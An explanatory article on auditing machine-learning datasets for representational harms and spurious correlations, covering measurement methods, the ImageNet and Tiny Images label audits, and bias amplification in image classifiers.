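# Auditing Machine-Learning Datasets for Representational Harms and Spurious Correlations

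## What a dataset audit looks for and how it measures it

A dataset audit systematically examines the contents, labels and collection methods of the data used to train a machine-learning model. Testing the finished model, by contrast, means feeding it inputs and scoring its outputs. Auditors look mainly for content that demeans or stereotypes groups of people, for groups that are missing from the data, and for accidental patterns that a model will learn in place of the intended ones.

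The need for audits grew with the datasets. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how, as models came to need more examples, researchers replaced slow, skilled annotation with web scraping and crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Some of the resulting datasets hold hundreds of millions of items, far more than anyone can read through before training starts.

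### How a model learns from examples

In the simplest case, each training example pairs an input with an answer, such as a photograph with the label "cow" or an image with its caption. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training software runs a batch of examples through the model, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predictions move away from the answers), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this process many times. The usual goal is to minimise the average loss over all the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

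A classifier can fit its training data without distinguishing an animal from its background. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses the standard example of cows and camels. Photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by checking the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow in the desert. The paper points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

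*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a background feature correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the object, minimising the average loss will favour the background. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns even when a more complex one predicts equally well, which researchers call simplicity bias.

### Representational harm

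An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or medical care. A representational harm lies in how a system or a dataset depicts a group. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, stress that it affects the standing of the whole group, not only the person in the picture. Their subject is image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs, and they identify four types of harm:

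- Reifying a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A classifier that sorts every face into "male" or "female" presupposes that gender is visible and that there are only two.
- Stereotyping applies an over-generalised belief about a group, as when a system tags photographs of female doctors "nurse".
- Demeaning suggests that a group deserves less respect. The tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes does this without any slur.
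- Erasing is a failure to recognise a group or the things bound up with it, as when a system does not apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs.

They separately discuss denying people the ability to identify themselves, which they class as a harm to individuals that can contribute to any of the four types. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) counts it as a fifth type.

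These examples all come from model outputs, but a dataset can do representational harm before anyone trains a model on it. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes "downstream" harms, which arise from trained models, from harms inherent in the data, such as slurs in a list of labels or pornographic images included without the subjects' consent.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

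Machine learning is a poor fit for the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, in which neither variable causes the other and the link is due to chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so a model could use it to predict tides quite well. In the papers they surveyed, few researchers relied on a formal causal definition. Most called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm.

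The second of those reasons is close to the most useful definition for an audit. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but has no stable connection with what the label should capture. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it.

The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the size of each group:

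| Group | Training images | Result of judging by background alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | all right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | all right |

A rule that ignored the bird altogether would therefore label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%.

Researchers expose such a rule by measuring worst-group accuracy. They split the test images by label and background, compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest figure. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, in the standard way. It fitted the training images perfectly and averaged 97.3% on the test images, but it scored only 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would score about 50%. The average was still high because they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of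 the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by at most 1.2 percentage points.

The problem persists in newer models. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles both images and text, on Waterbirds and instructed it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, scored 60.0% and 31.5%. Neither model was trained on Waterbirds for the test, so any reliance on backgrounds came from earlier training.

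The CLIP figure needs careful interpretation because, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns, accuracy does not separate reliance on the background from ordinary confusion between similar classes. CLIP's overall accuracy of 60.0% suggests that it was simply poor at sorting these birds. On a set of dog breeds with shifted backgrounds, the same model's accuracy on its worst group never fell below 79.6%.

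### Where the two defects overlap

Some shortcuts depend on membership in a social group. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but it fell to 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Mislabelling hair colour does little harm, but if the label were an occupation, the same imbalance would lead the network to tag some female doctors as "nurse".

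Other shortcuts involve no social group. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection labelled bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data that fairness researchers use, lists the sensitive features of Waterbirds as "none".

Conversely, a stereotype can be statistically accurate. *Datasets* defines stereotypes as associations that correctly reflect the world but that people attribute to social and historical prejudice, and reserves "bias" for incorrect associations. Katzman and colleagues describe a system that tends to tag men with their professions and women with their appearance. Every tag could be correct, but the system would still portray men and women differently.

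Some researchers would also call that pattern spurious because it causes harm. Keeping the terms separate seems better because the remedies differ. A more representative sample can weaken an accidental correlation between birds and backgrounds, but it will reproduce a stereotype that is accurate.

### Counting

The simplest measurement is a group's share of the dataset, such as the percentage of images that show women. A share means little without a reference point, which could be equal shares, the national population, or the people who do a given job. Choosing the reference is a judgement that the auditor has to defend.

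Co-occurrence goes a step further and counts how often two things appear in the same example. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 captions go with images of women, that 200 captions contain the word "nurse", and that 160 of those 200 go with women. If the word and the gender had nothing to do with each other, 40% of the 200, or 80 captions, would go with women. The actual number is twice that. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio, usually to base 2:

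PMI = log₂ [ P(woman and "nurse") ÷ (P(woman) × P("nurse")) ] = log₂ (0.016 ÷ 0.008) = log₂ 2 = 1

A PMI of 0 means that the pair occurs as often as expected by chance. Each additional point means it occurs twice as often, and a negative value means it occurs less often than expected. The other 6,000 captions contain "nurse" 40 times, compared with 120 expected by chance, which gives a PMI of about −1.6. Mutual information is the average PMI over all combinations, weighted by how often each occurs, and measures how well one feature predicts another in a single number.

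PMI has a well-known weakness for rare words. Wang and colleagues used a different measure to rank suspicious words in captions: the joint probability minus what chance predicts. Three words from the same invented collection show how far the two can disagree:

| Word | Captions | With women | Chance predicts | PMI | Difference in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "nurse" | 200 | 160 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.0080 |
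| A word used once | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.00006 |
| A very common word | 5,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.0100 |

Ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) puts a word that occurs only once at the top, while ranking them by the difference puts a very common word there, even if its skew is slight. If an auditor reports only one ranking, the choice of measure partly determines the finding.

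Confidence intervals address the rare-word problem more directly. If the 10,000 captions are a random sample from a larger collection, an estimated 80% of the collection's "nurse" captions go with women, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. The whole interval is well above the 40% expected by chance. If only five captions contained "nurse" and four of them went with women, the estimate would also be 80%, but the interval would run from about 28% to 99%, which includes 40%.

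When auditors test many words at once, some confidence intervals can exclude zero by chance. Wang and colleagues examined up to 500 types of object for differences in how often captions correctly mentioned them, and kept those whose 95% interval excluded zero, which were 23 for gender and 20 for skin tone. Even if no differences existed, about 25 of 500 such intervals would exclude zero. Some of the cases look real, such as captions that mention ties on men and omit them on women, but the number of cases is weak evidence of real differences.

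Many counts rest on human labels, and auditors then need to know whether two annotators would give the same ones. Raw agreement flatters them when one answer is much more common. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 captions as demeaning and agree on 5 of those. They also agree on 85 harmless captions, so their raw agreement is 90%. Two people marking 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

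κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The scale puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, so 0.44 is a good deal less impressive than 90%.

A high kappa shows that annotators agree, but their labels can still be wrong. *Datasets* uses measurement theory's distinction between reliability, which is the consistency of repeated measurements, and validity, which is whether they capture the intended thing. Annotators can agree perfectly on a stranger's perceived gender and still contradict how that person identifies. Wang and colleagues used annotations of perceived gender in their own study and acknowledge that this may have mislabelled or erased some people, which is one of the harms they set out to measure.

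### Reading

Reading through a dataset can reveal problems that nobody thought to count. The easiest place to start is the list of labels, which may be short enough to read in full even when there are too many images to look through. The list can contain insults that no statistic would reveal.

Inspecting the examples takes longer. Paullada and colleagues describe an artist, Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching all of *Moments in Time*, a video dataset from MIT, and found footage of violence, assault and death. Most auditors inspect a random sample instead, which represents common content fairly well but can easily miss rare, disturbing examples.

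Some defects are visible only to people with the right knowledge. In a study summarised by Paullada and colleagues, Caswell and colleagues recruited volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The volunteers found that web-scraped text collections were full of mistranslations and passages labelled with the wrong language.

Auditors also trace how people made the data. For example, the captions in Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images, come from alt-text, the short description attached to an image on a web page. Wang and colleagues report that the dataset's makers automatically replaced names with general terms, so that a performer's name became "actor". Anyone who counted the word "actor" without knowing this would mistake a cleaning program's substitutions for words that people chose when writing captions.

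### Using the two together

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) proposes organising audits of large unlabelled datasets around who is in the data, what content is there, and how the two are associated. The first question covers faces, pronouns and words for social groups. The second covers topics, sexual or violent material, and the websites and dates the data came from. The third combines the first two, for example by listing the topics that most often accompany words for a particular group.

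Díaz and colleagues also have auditors record whether each signal comes straight from the data or is predicted by another model. Software can count pronouns directly, but estimating the age of a person in a photograph requires a classifier, whose errors then enter the audit. They know of no reliable automatic method for some tasks, such as finding hateful symbols in images.

Researchers tried one audit framework on C4, a large collection of web text. Terms for old age appeared 110,000 times, and the words most associated with them included "dementia" and "degeneration". The associated topics leaned towards medical conditions, assisted living and skin care, and the researchers thought the last of these probably reflected anti-ageing products. Deleting these texts would be easy, but it would also remove mentions of older people, who are already under-represented.

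A second trial, on the 400 million image and text pairs of LAION-400M, shows more plainly why a person needs to interpret the counts. The software labeled text containing "heterosexuality" with the topic "LGBT Porn" more often than with any other. Díaz and colleagues suggest that the word names a subgenre of pornographic video, in which case the count describes part of the porn industry and is weak evidence of how the web depicts straight people. They also found that filtering out sexual content might remove nearly half the occurrences of some identity terms, so fixing a problem found under the second question could worsen the result for the first.

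Auditors also have to read before they count, to decide which words go on the list. Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify every problematic tag or pairing in advance.

### Audits of data and tests of models

An audit can find harm that exists whether or not anyone trains a model. It can also trace a skew to its source before anyone pays for training, whereas a model's outputs alone rarely reveal the source. Ordinary model tests can miss shortcuts if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, because both sets then contain the same spurious correlation and relying on it raises the score. Sagawa and colleagues could measure worst-group accuracy only because they already knew which groups to compare. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that earlier methods for finding spurious correlations search for subsets where a model does badly on a defined task, which leaves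 out datasets that have no clear measure of performance.

An audit cannot establish whether a defect in the data will propagate, meaning pass into a model's behaviour. According to *Datasets*, imbalances and stereotypes sometimes propagate, in ways that are hard to predict. Waterbirds gives unusually clean evidence, because Sagawa and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed only the training. Standard training reached 6.7% accuracy on the worst group after one pass through the data and 60.0% after 300 passes. A method that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss reached 86.0% after one pass. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% throughout. Counting the images could not have predicted which of these models would result. A model can also be more skewed than its data, which researchers call bias amplification.

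The most informative studies compare the data with the model. Wang and colleagues did this for COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and VinVL, a system that writes captions. They searched both the human captions and the system's captions for demeaning words. Because many words have several meanings, they gave a range as well as a best estimate. They estimated that 58 human captions (between 13 and 2,492) and no system captions (between 0 and 977) contained demeaning words. The ranges are too wide to support a firm conclusion, but the estimates suggest that the system mostly did not reproduce this defect, probably because it writes blander captions than people do.

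The same comparison revealed errors that people would have missed by reading only the human captions. Sixty-five percent of VinVL's captions included at least one word that the humans' labels for the image did not support, or that no image could show. Wang and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound on stereotyping, since many of the errors have other causes. They rank the cases so that people can read the most suspicious first.

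## ImageNet and Tiny Images: offensive labels for people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and other computer scientists announced it in a 2009 paper and released this full version in 2011. By November 2024 researchers had cited the 2009 paper more than 76,000 times, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Most of these researchers use a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition. Only three of those categories describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full collection, usually called ImageNet-21K, originally had 2,832 categories of people, with about 1.2 million pictures.

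### How the defects got in

The makers took their category names from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into "synsets", one for each concept, and arranges them in a hierarchy in which a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. Like any thorough inventory of English nouns, it includes slurs. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, explain that the ImageNet team dropped every synset whose definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but some offensive synsets had no warning.

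Software then looked up each remaining noun in several image search engines. At the time, these engines matched words in captions and tags, and only about 10% of the results were right. The engines also favoured the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" returned mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Even searches for words with no particular look, such as "philanthropist", returned images.

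Finally, more than 50,000 crowdworkers checked over 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw one concept, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on those that showed the concept. Workers judged only the pictures, so this step did not remove offensive labels. It could also strengthen stereotypes. People tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, especially if it fits their expectations, and ImageNet kept only pictures on which enough workers agreed, such as those of people in costume for "Bahamian".

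### What reading the labels revealed

Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of technology, and the artist Trevor Paglen found offensive labels by browsing ImageNet's categories for people and the images in them. Their essay *Excavating AI* (2019) lists categories for nationalities, races and jobs alongside "Bad Person", "Loser", "Kleptomaniac", "Spinster" and many racist and misogynistic slurs. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled a "snob".

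The hierarchy also had problems. "Hermaphrodite" was a subcategory of "Bisexual", which was itself under "Sensualist". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although academic rank isn't visible in a person's face. Counting the pictures in each category would not have revealed these problems, because the category with the most pictures was the fairly mild "gal", followed by "grandfather" and "dad".

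Crawford and Paglen also trained a classifier on only the people categories and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*. Visitors uploaded a photograph, software found the faces, and the classifier gave each face a label, often an offensive one. The dataset's labels propagated directly to the model's output, but this was by design, since the classifier could choose only from the people categories. As Crawford and Paglen acknowledge, people typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. Their experiment is good evidence of what a model trained on these categories would do, but it doesn't show that anyone had put such a model to serious use.

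### The makers' own audit

Five researchers, including Li and Deng, who helped create ImageNet, began auditing the dataset in September 2018. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the 1,000 competition categories. They announced their first results on 17 September 2019, two days before the date on Crawford and Paglen's essay.

Twelve graduate students from four countries first read the names and definitions of all 2,832 people categories. They marked a category "offensive" if it was a slur or an obscenity, and "sensitive" if it could cause offence when applied inappropriately. They were to err on the side of caution when in doubt. They judged 1,593 categories unsafe, which together held 600,040 pictures. The counts in Yang and colleagues' announcement imply that only 438 of these categories were offensive and the other 1,155 were sensitive. Nearly three quarters of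 the unsafe categories were therefore otherwise harmless words, like "orphan", "theist" and "Zen Buddhist", that become a problem when software applies them to a stranger.

A dozen students from one university department are a narrow group to judge what offends people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report other offensive categories.

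The researchers then tested whether people could see the remaining 1,239 categories in a photograph. Crowdworkers rated how easily they could picture each word, which psychologists call imageability, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 words with obvious answers, discarded workers who did badly on them, and averaged about nine ratings per category. The median was 2.60. Only 158 categories, containing 133,697 pictures, reached the cut-off of 4. These included "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20), but not "bookworm" (3.77) or "hobbyist" (1.20).

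The rating imperfectly measures what the researchers wanted to know. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, and workers can easily picture their own daughters, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to unfamiliar words. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a model classifies the imageable categories more accurately. They trained a standard network on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 training pictures from each. It correctly labelled 63.8% of test pictures from the imageable categories and 53.0% from the others, where guessing would get less than 1% right. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was only 0.23, as the network learned many categories that people say they cannot picture. It reached 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in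 ancient times) because the search engines had returned distinctive old artefacts and the workers had let them through. The network used the artefacts as a shortcut, and some of the pictures showed no person at all. If a category's pictures repeat a stereotype, a model can presumably learn the stereotype just as easily.

For the last part of the audit, crowdworkers recorded the perceived gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 pictures, 100 from each of the 139 remaining categories that were large enough. At least two workers had to agree on each answer. Women were under-represented overall. On average, only 6.2% of the labels for skin colour were "dark", and the categories with high shares mostly matched stereotypes:

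| Category | Pictures labelled "dark" |
| --- | --- |
| Rapper | 66.4% |
| First lady | 51.9% |
| Basketball player | 34.5% |
| Average of 139 categories | 6.2% |

"First lady" is an exception because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama, who was first lady when the team collected them. The 6.2% figure comes without a baseline, such as the share of dark-skinned people in the world or in each occupation, but it is so low that most baselines would probably lead to the same conclusion.

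### The proposal to rebalance

The researchers chose not to publish these annotations, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress the person in the picture. They proposed a web page that would rebalance a category on request by deleting pictures of the over-represented groups. Users would choose the target, such as equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in a census. The page would also withhold 10% of the smallest group, to stop users from working out how annotators had labelled the deleted pictures.

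Rebalancing would have removed many pictures. In a category of 1,000 pictures with the average share of dark skin, 62 would show people with dark skin. If that were the smallest group, keeping 90% of it and matching it with equal numbers of people with light and medium skin would leave about 168 pictures. Balancing gender as well would leave still fewer, so Yang and colleagues limited the tool to one attribute at a time. They estimated that it could balance 131 categories for gender, 117 for skin colour and 81 for age. Because they kept the annotations private, outside researchers could not use them to compare a model's error rates across groups. Their project page links to the paper and a blog post but not to a rebalancing tool.

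In March 2021 the team replaced the full dataset on its website with a filtered version that kept only 158 of the 2,832 people categories. ImageNet (2021) gives the number of deleted categories as 2,702, but the total fell from 21,841 to 19,167, a drop of 2,674, which is also the difference between 2,832 and 158.

### People in pictures of objects

None of this affected the 1,000 competition categories, where people mostly appear incidentally, holding or wearing the labeled object. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, used face-analysis models to take a census of them. One model, InsightFace, found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. It classed 73,746 of them as men, with a mean age of 33, and 26,840 as women, with a mean age of 26. A second model, DEX, counted 132,201 people in the training pictures alone, but it also produced more false positives.

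Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Across the 1,000 categories, the two models' counts of people correlated at 0.97, but their estimates correlated at 0.72 for gender skew and 0.57 for mean age. The ratio of nearly three men to one woman probably holds despite errors of that size, but the age difference is less certain. Prabhu and Birhane themselves call classifying gender from appearance scientifically flawed, and they acknowledge the moral paradox of using such software in an ethical audit.

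They also measured how often objects co-occurred with perceived gender. Women appeared disproportionately with harps, cellos, oboes, flutes and violins, and men with drums, banjos, trombones, trumpets and saxophones. A classifier could use the instrument to predict perceived gender, or perceived gender to predict the instrument, but they did not test whether one does.

To find pornographic and voyeuristic pictures, Prabhu and Birhane first used a model to score every picture for sexual content. The average scores were highest in categories such as "bikini", "miniskirt" and "brassiere", where the people were mostly young women. Five volunteers then reviewed about 7,000 shortlisted pictures and unanimously judged 61 to be pornographic or voyeuristic, including 24 in the "bikini" category of people photographed on a beach without their consent. This count is a minimum, because the volunteers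 saw only a small part of the collection and any disagreement excluded a picture. Prabhu and Birhane could easily match people in such pictures to their real identities with a commercial face-search engine, and they found teachers and professors among them.

### Why the makers of Tiny Images withdrew it

In the same audit, Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among the labels of the Tiny Images dataset. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, describe collecting 79,302,017 pictures from the internet, storing each at 32 by 32 pixels, and labelling them loosely with 75,062 nouns from WordNet. They took ImageNet's first two steps but not the third, and did not check the words thoroughly. Nearly 2,000 pictures carried the N-word, and others carried labels such as "child molester", according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Researchers had cited the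 dataset more than 1,700 times, and Prabhu and Birhane knew of no earlier audit of it.

Torralba admitted that the team should have screened the pictures by hand. Robitzki reported for the news site Futurism that the team first planned to take the dataset offline and clean it, but soon decided to withdraw it for good. In their statement, which The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reproduces, they explained that the dataset had 80 million pictures, each so small that people often could not tell what it showed, so even a full manual inspection could not guarantee finding every offensive one. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and to delete their copies.

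Prabhu and Birhane had recommended cleaning the labels. This would have been feasible, since a few people can read 75,062 nouns, as the students did with 2,832. But it would have left any offensive pictures filed under harmless nouns. Later collections of captioned web pictures have no fixed list of labels to read.

The makers also wrote that such data contributes to harmful biases in systems trained on it. That is plausible, but neither their letter nor the audit measured it in a trained model. Withdrawing the dataset may make it harder to measure. A year earlier, Crawford and Paglen had objected to the withdrawal of other image collections because copies remain in use while researchers lose the means of tracing a model's faults to their source. WordNet's vocabulary had also spread to another large collection, Tencent ML-Images, where Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories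 that ImageNet's makers had rejected.

### What the 2021 version of ImageNet kept

Luccioni and Crawford (2024) gave the repair its fullest test in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, a second audit that covered the filtered version. They agreed that removing the worst categories was an important step, but found 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories still in the dataset under other labels. Many pictures had belonged to several categories, and deleting one category left the copies in the others. Some of the remaining labels were harmless, such as "singer" for pictures from "songstress". But pictures from "cover girl" were under "G-string", and pictures from "lover" were under "bosom". The leftover pictures amount to roughly one for every forty of the million or so that the team removed.

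The 158 categories that had passed both tests had more serious problems. Luccioni and Crawford describe "model" as almost entirely sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Birth" included graphic close-ups, and "sleeper" included people asleep on trains and in bed who did not know they were being photographed. Thousands of people were identifiable, including children, and none had consented.

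The graduate students were instructed to judge only whether words were offensive, although Luccioni and Crawford write that they assessed images. This explains how these pictures passed the screening, since "model", "birth" and "sleeper" are inoffensive words. Yang and colleagues had warned that "safe" described only the label.

Another criticism may be overstated. Luccioni and Crawford say "rapper" contains only images of Black men, but the earlier annotators labelled 66.4% of their sample from it "dark". The annotators may have labelled lighter-skinned Black men "medium", or "only" may be too strong. Either way, the category is heavily skewed.

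### Who uses the repaired version

A corrected dataset also has to reach the people who train models. Luccioni and Crawford checked which version of ImageNet-21K was used to train 65 models in timm, a large public library of pretrained image models. These models have already been trained on a large dataset, so other developers can download them and adapt them to new tasks.

| Version of ImageNet-21K | All 65 models | The 20 from 2022 and 2023 |
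| --- | --- | --- |
| Official, 2011 (withdrawn) | 24 | 9 |
| Google's copy of the 2011 version | 32 | 4 |
| Microsoft's copy, with the deleted categories | 6 | 6 |
| Shortened version without small categories | 2 | 0 |
| Official, 2021 (filtered) | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 20 models that came after the filtered version used it. The usual summary, one model in 65, is a little unfair because it counts many models older than the filtered version. Developers of the other 19 may have wanted results comparable with earlier work, or may have already had the old files on their servers.

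More recent publications report different sizes for ImageNet. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports training on 13,153,500 pictures in 19,167 categories, exactly the figures for the filtered version. *VISReg* (2026) and a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), report 14.2 million pictures, the size of the 2011 version, and the textbook also gives the old number of categories. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025) gives about 16 million pictures, which matches neither version. These few examples cannot show which version is more common, but at least some researchers were still using the withdrawn one, or describing their data by its figures, five years after its replacement.

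The old data also remains in use through models trained on it. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) used pretrained image networks to build models that handle both images and text. These networks included Google's original Vision Transformer, a type that Luccioni and Crawford list under Google's copy of the 2011 data. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) compared medical networks with one trained on ImageNet-21K.

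Training on the full ImageNet collection can improve a model. *CanViT* (2026) compared the same model after training on the full set and on the 1,000-category subset. The full set raised its score on outlining objects in scenes from 43.4% to 45.9%, but made almost no difference to recognising the 1,000 categories. The smaller set remains the standard for training and evaluation, partly because the full set is hard to obtain, according to *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026).

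A model trained on the 2011 version will not necessarily call anyone a loser. When developers adapt a pretrained network, they usually replace the final part, which holds the category names. The pruned-attention study did this when it moved its network to the 1,000 categories. The textbook ignores the labels throughout training, so the insults cannot directly affect the model. Training still uses the pictures, which are skewed and lack consent. None of these audits tested how much the offensive labels alter the rest of a network, which remains an open question.

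### Whether filtering can be enough

Yang and colleagues argue that the data should be cleaned because adjusting the training method alone is unlikely to be enough. Most methods for making a model fairer need annotations of gender or skin colour anyway. The researchers see legitimate uses for recognising what people are doing, such as spotting swimmers for safety monitoring, but want developers to consider the ethics of each application separately. They do not claim that the 158 categories are free of problems, and they ask whether "basketball player" should be replaced by a label for a person interacting with a basketball.

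Crawford and Paglen argue that neither deleting offensive terms nor equalising skin tones solves the problem. Labelling people "debtor" or "snob" assumes that character is visible in the face, which was the central error of physiognomy, and less offensive categories can rest on the same assumption. Luccioni and Crawford call the practice "automated essentialism". They question why someone hanging up laundry is labelled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother". The picture shows an action or a situation, and the label turns it into an identity. "Stranger" does not describe the person at all, since everyone is a stranger to somebody. They conclude that dataset makers should stop assigning categories to people.

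The objection is convincing for character, family relations, religion and nationality, and the makers' audit had already removed most such categories. It is weaker for "skier", because a photograph can show that someone is skiing. Little is lost, though, by labelling the activity instead of the person, as the basketball suggestion would do, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to.

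They disagree more about auditing itself. Calculating the 6.2% required sorting people by skin colour from their photographs, and Luccioni and Crawford do the same informally when they report that the rappers are all Black men. A strict ban on such judgements would protect people from wrong labels but also hide who is missing. One alternative is to ask the people in the pictures. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose makers paid the participants, obtained their agreement and let them state their own age and gender. The makers of ImageNet took their 14 million photographs from search engines, so they had no practical way to do this.

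## Cooking pictures and gender: how classifiers exaggerate a skew in their labels

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested whether a model learns the links between gender and activities or objects in two image collections. They counted how often each activity or object appeared with a man or a woman, trained a model on the pictures, and repeated the count on the model's predictions. On average, the predictions were more skewed than the data, an effect called bias amplification. Three years later, Prabhu and Birhane found links between musical instruments and perceived gender in a different image collection, but did not test whether a classifier learns them.

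### Counting the skew twice

The first collection, imSitu, has labels for the verb each picture shows and for the people and things involved. A cooking picture might have "woman" as the agent (the person doing the action) and "spatula" as the tool. Zhao and colleagues removed verbs that do not normally involve people, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 pictures. The second collection, COCO, has labels for everyday objects but not for gender, so the researchers took perceived gender from the captions. They dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept 66 objects that often appear with people.

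The gender ratio of an activity is a simple division:

b(cooking, woman) = cooking pictures with a woman ÷ cooking pictures with a woman or a man

In the training pictures this ratio was 0.66. When the trained model labelled new pictures, it was 0.84. Women therefore cooked about twice as often as men in the data and more than five times as often in the predictions. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women and men in percentage points.)

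To get a single score, Zhao and colleagues took the majority gender for each activity, subtracted its training ratio from its predicted ratio, and averaged the differences:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ number of activities) × Σ (predicted b − training b)

Three of their verbs show the calculation:

| Verb | Majority gender | Training ratio | Predicted ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
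| Cooking | Women | 0.660 | 0.840 | 0.180 |
| Serving | Women | 0.598 | 0.878 | 0.280 |
| Tuning | Men | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.122 |

The mean for these three is 0.582 ÷ 3 = 0.194, but they are striking examples. The mean over all the verbs was 0.050, and fewer than half (46%) showed any amplification. For the objects in COCO, the mean was 0.036, and about two thirds showed some amplification. Amplification was larger where the data was already very skewed. Verbs with a training ratio above 0.7 averaged 0.072, and objects above that ratio averaged 0.081.

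### Why accuracy favours the majority

Training rewards correct answers and does not penalise a lopsided pattern of guesses. Suppose a cook is facing away from the camera and the model cannot tell the person's gender. If 66% of cooks in the training data are women, guessing "woman" every time will be right 66% of the time. Guessing "woman" at random for 66% of such pictures and "man" for the rest would preserve the training ratio but be right only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). A model that maximises accuracy will therefore guess "woman" for every unclear picture, which exaggerates the skew in the training data.

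A model that judged every clear picture correctly and guessed "woman" for the rest would raise the ratio from 0.66 to 0.84 if about 53% of the pictures were unclear (0.18 ÷ 0.34). That much uncertainty is plausible for the imSitu model, which scored only about 24% on the standard accuracy test. The model also scored combinations of labels together, so evidence of cooking could directly raise the score for "woman".

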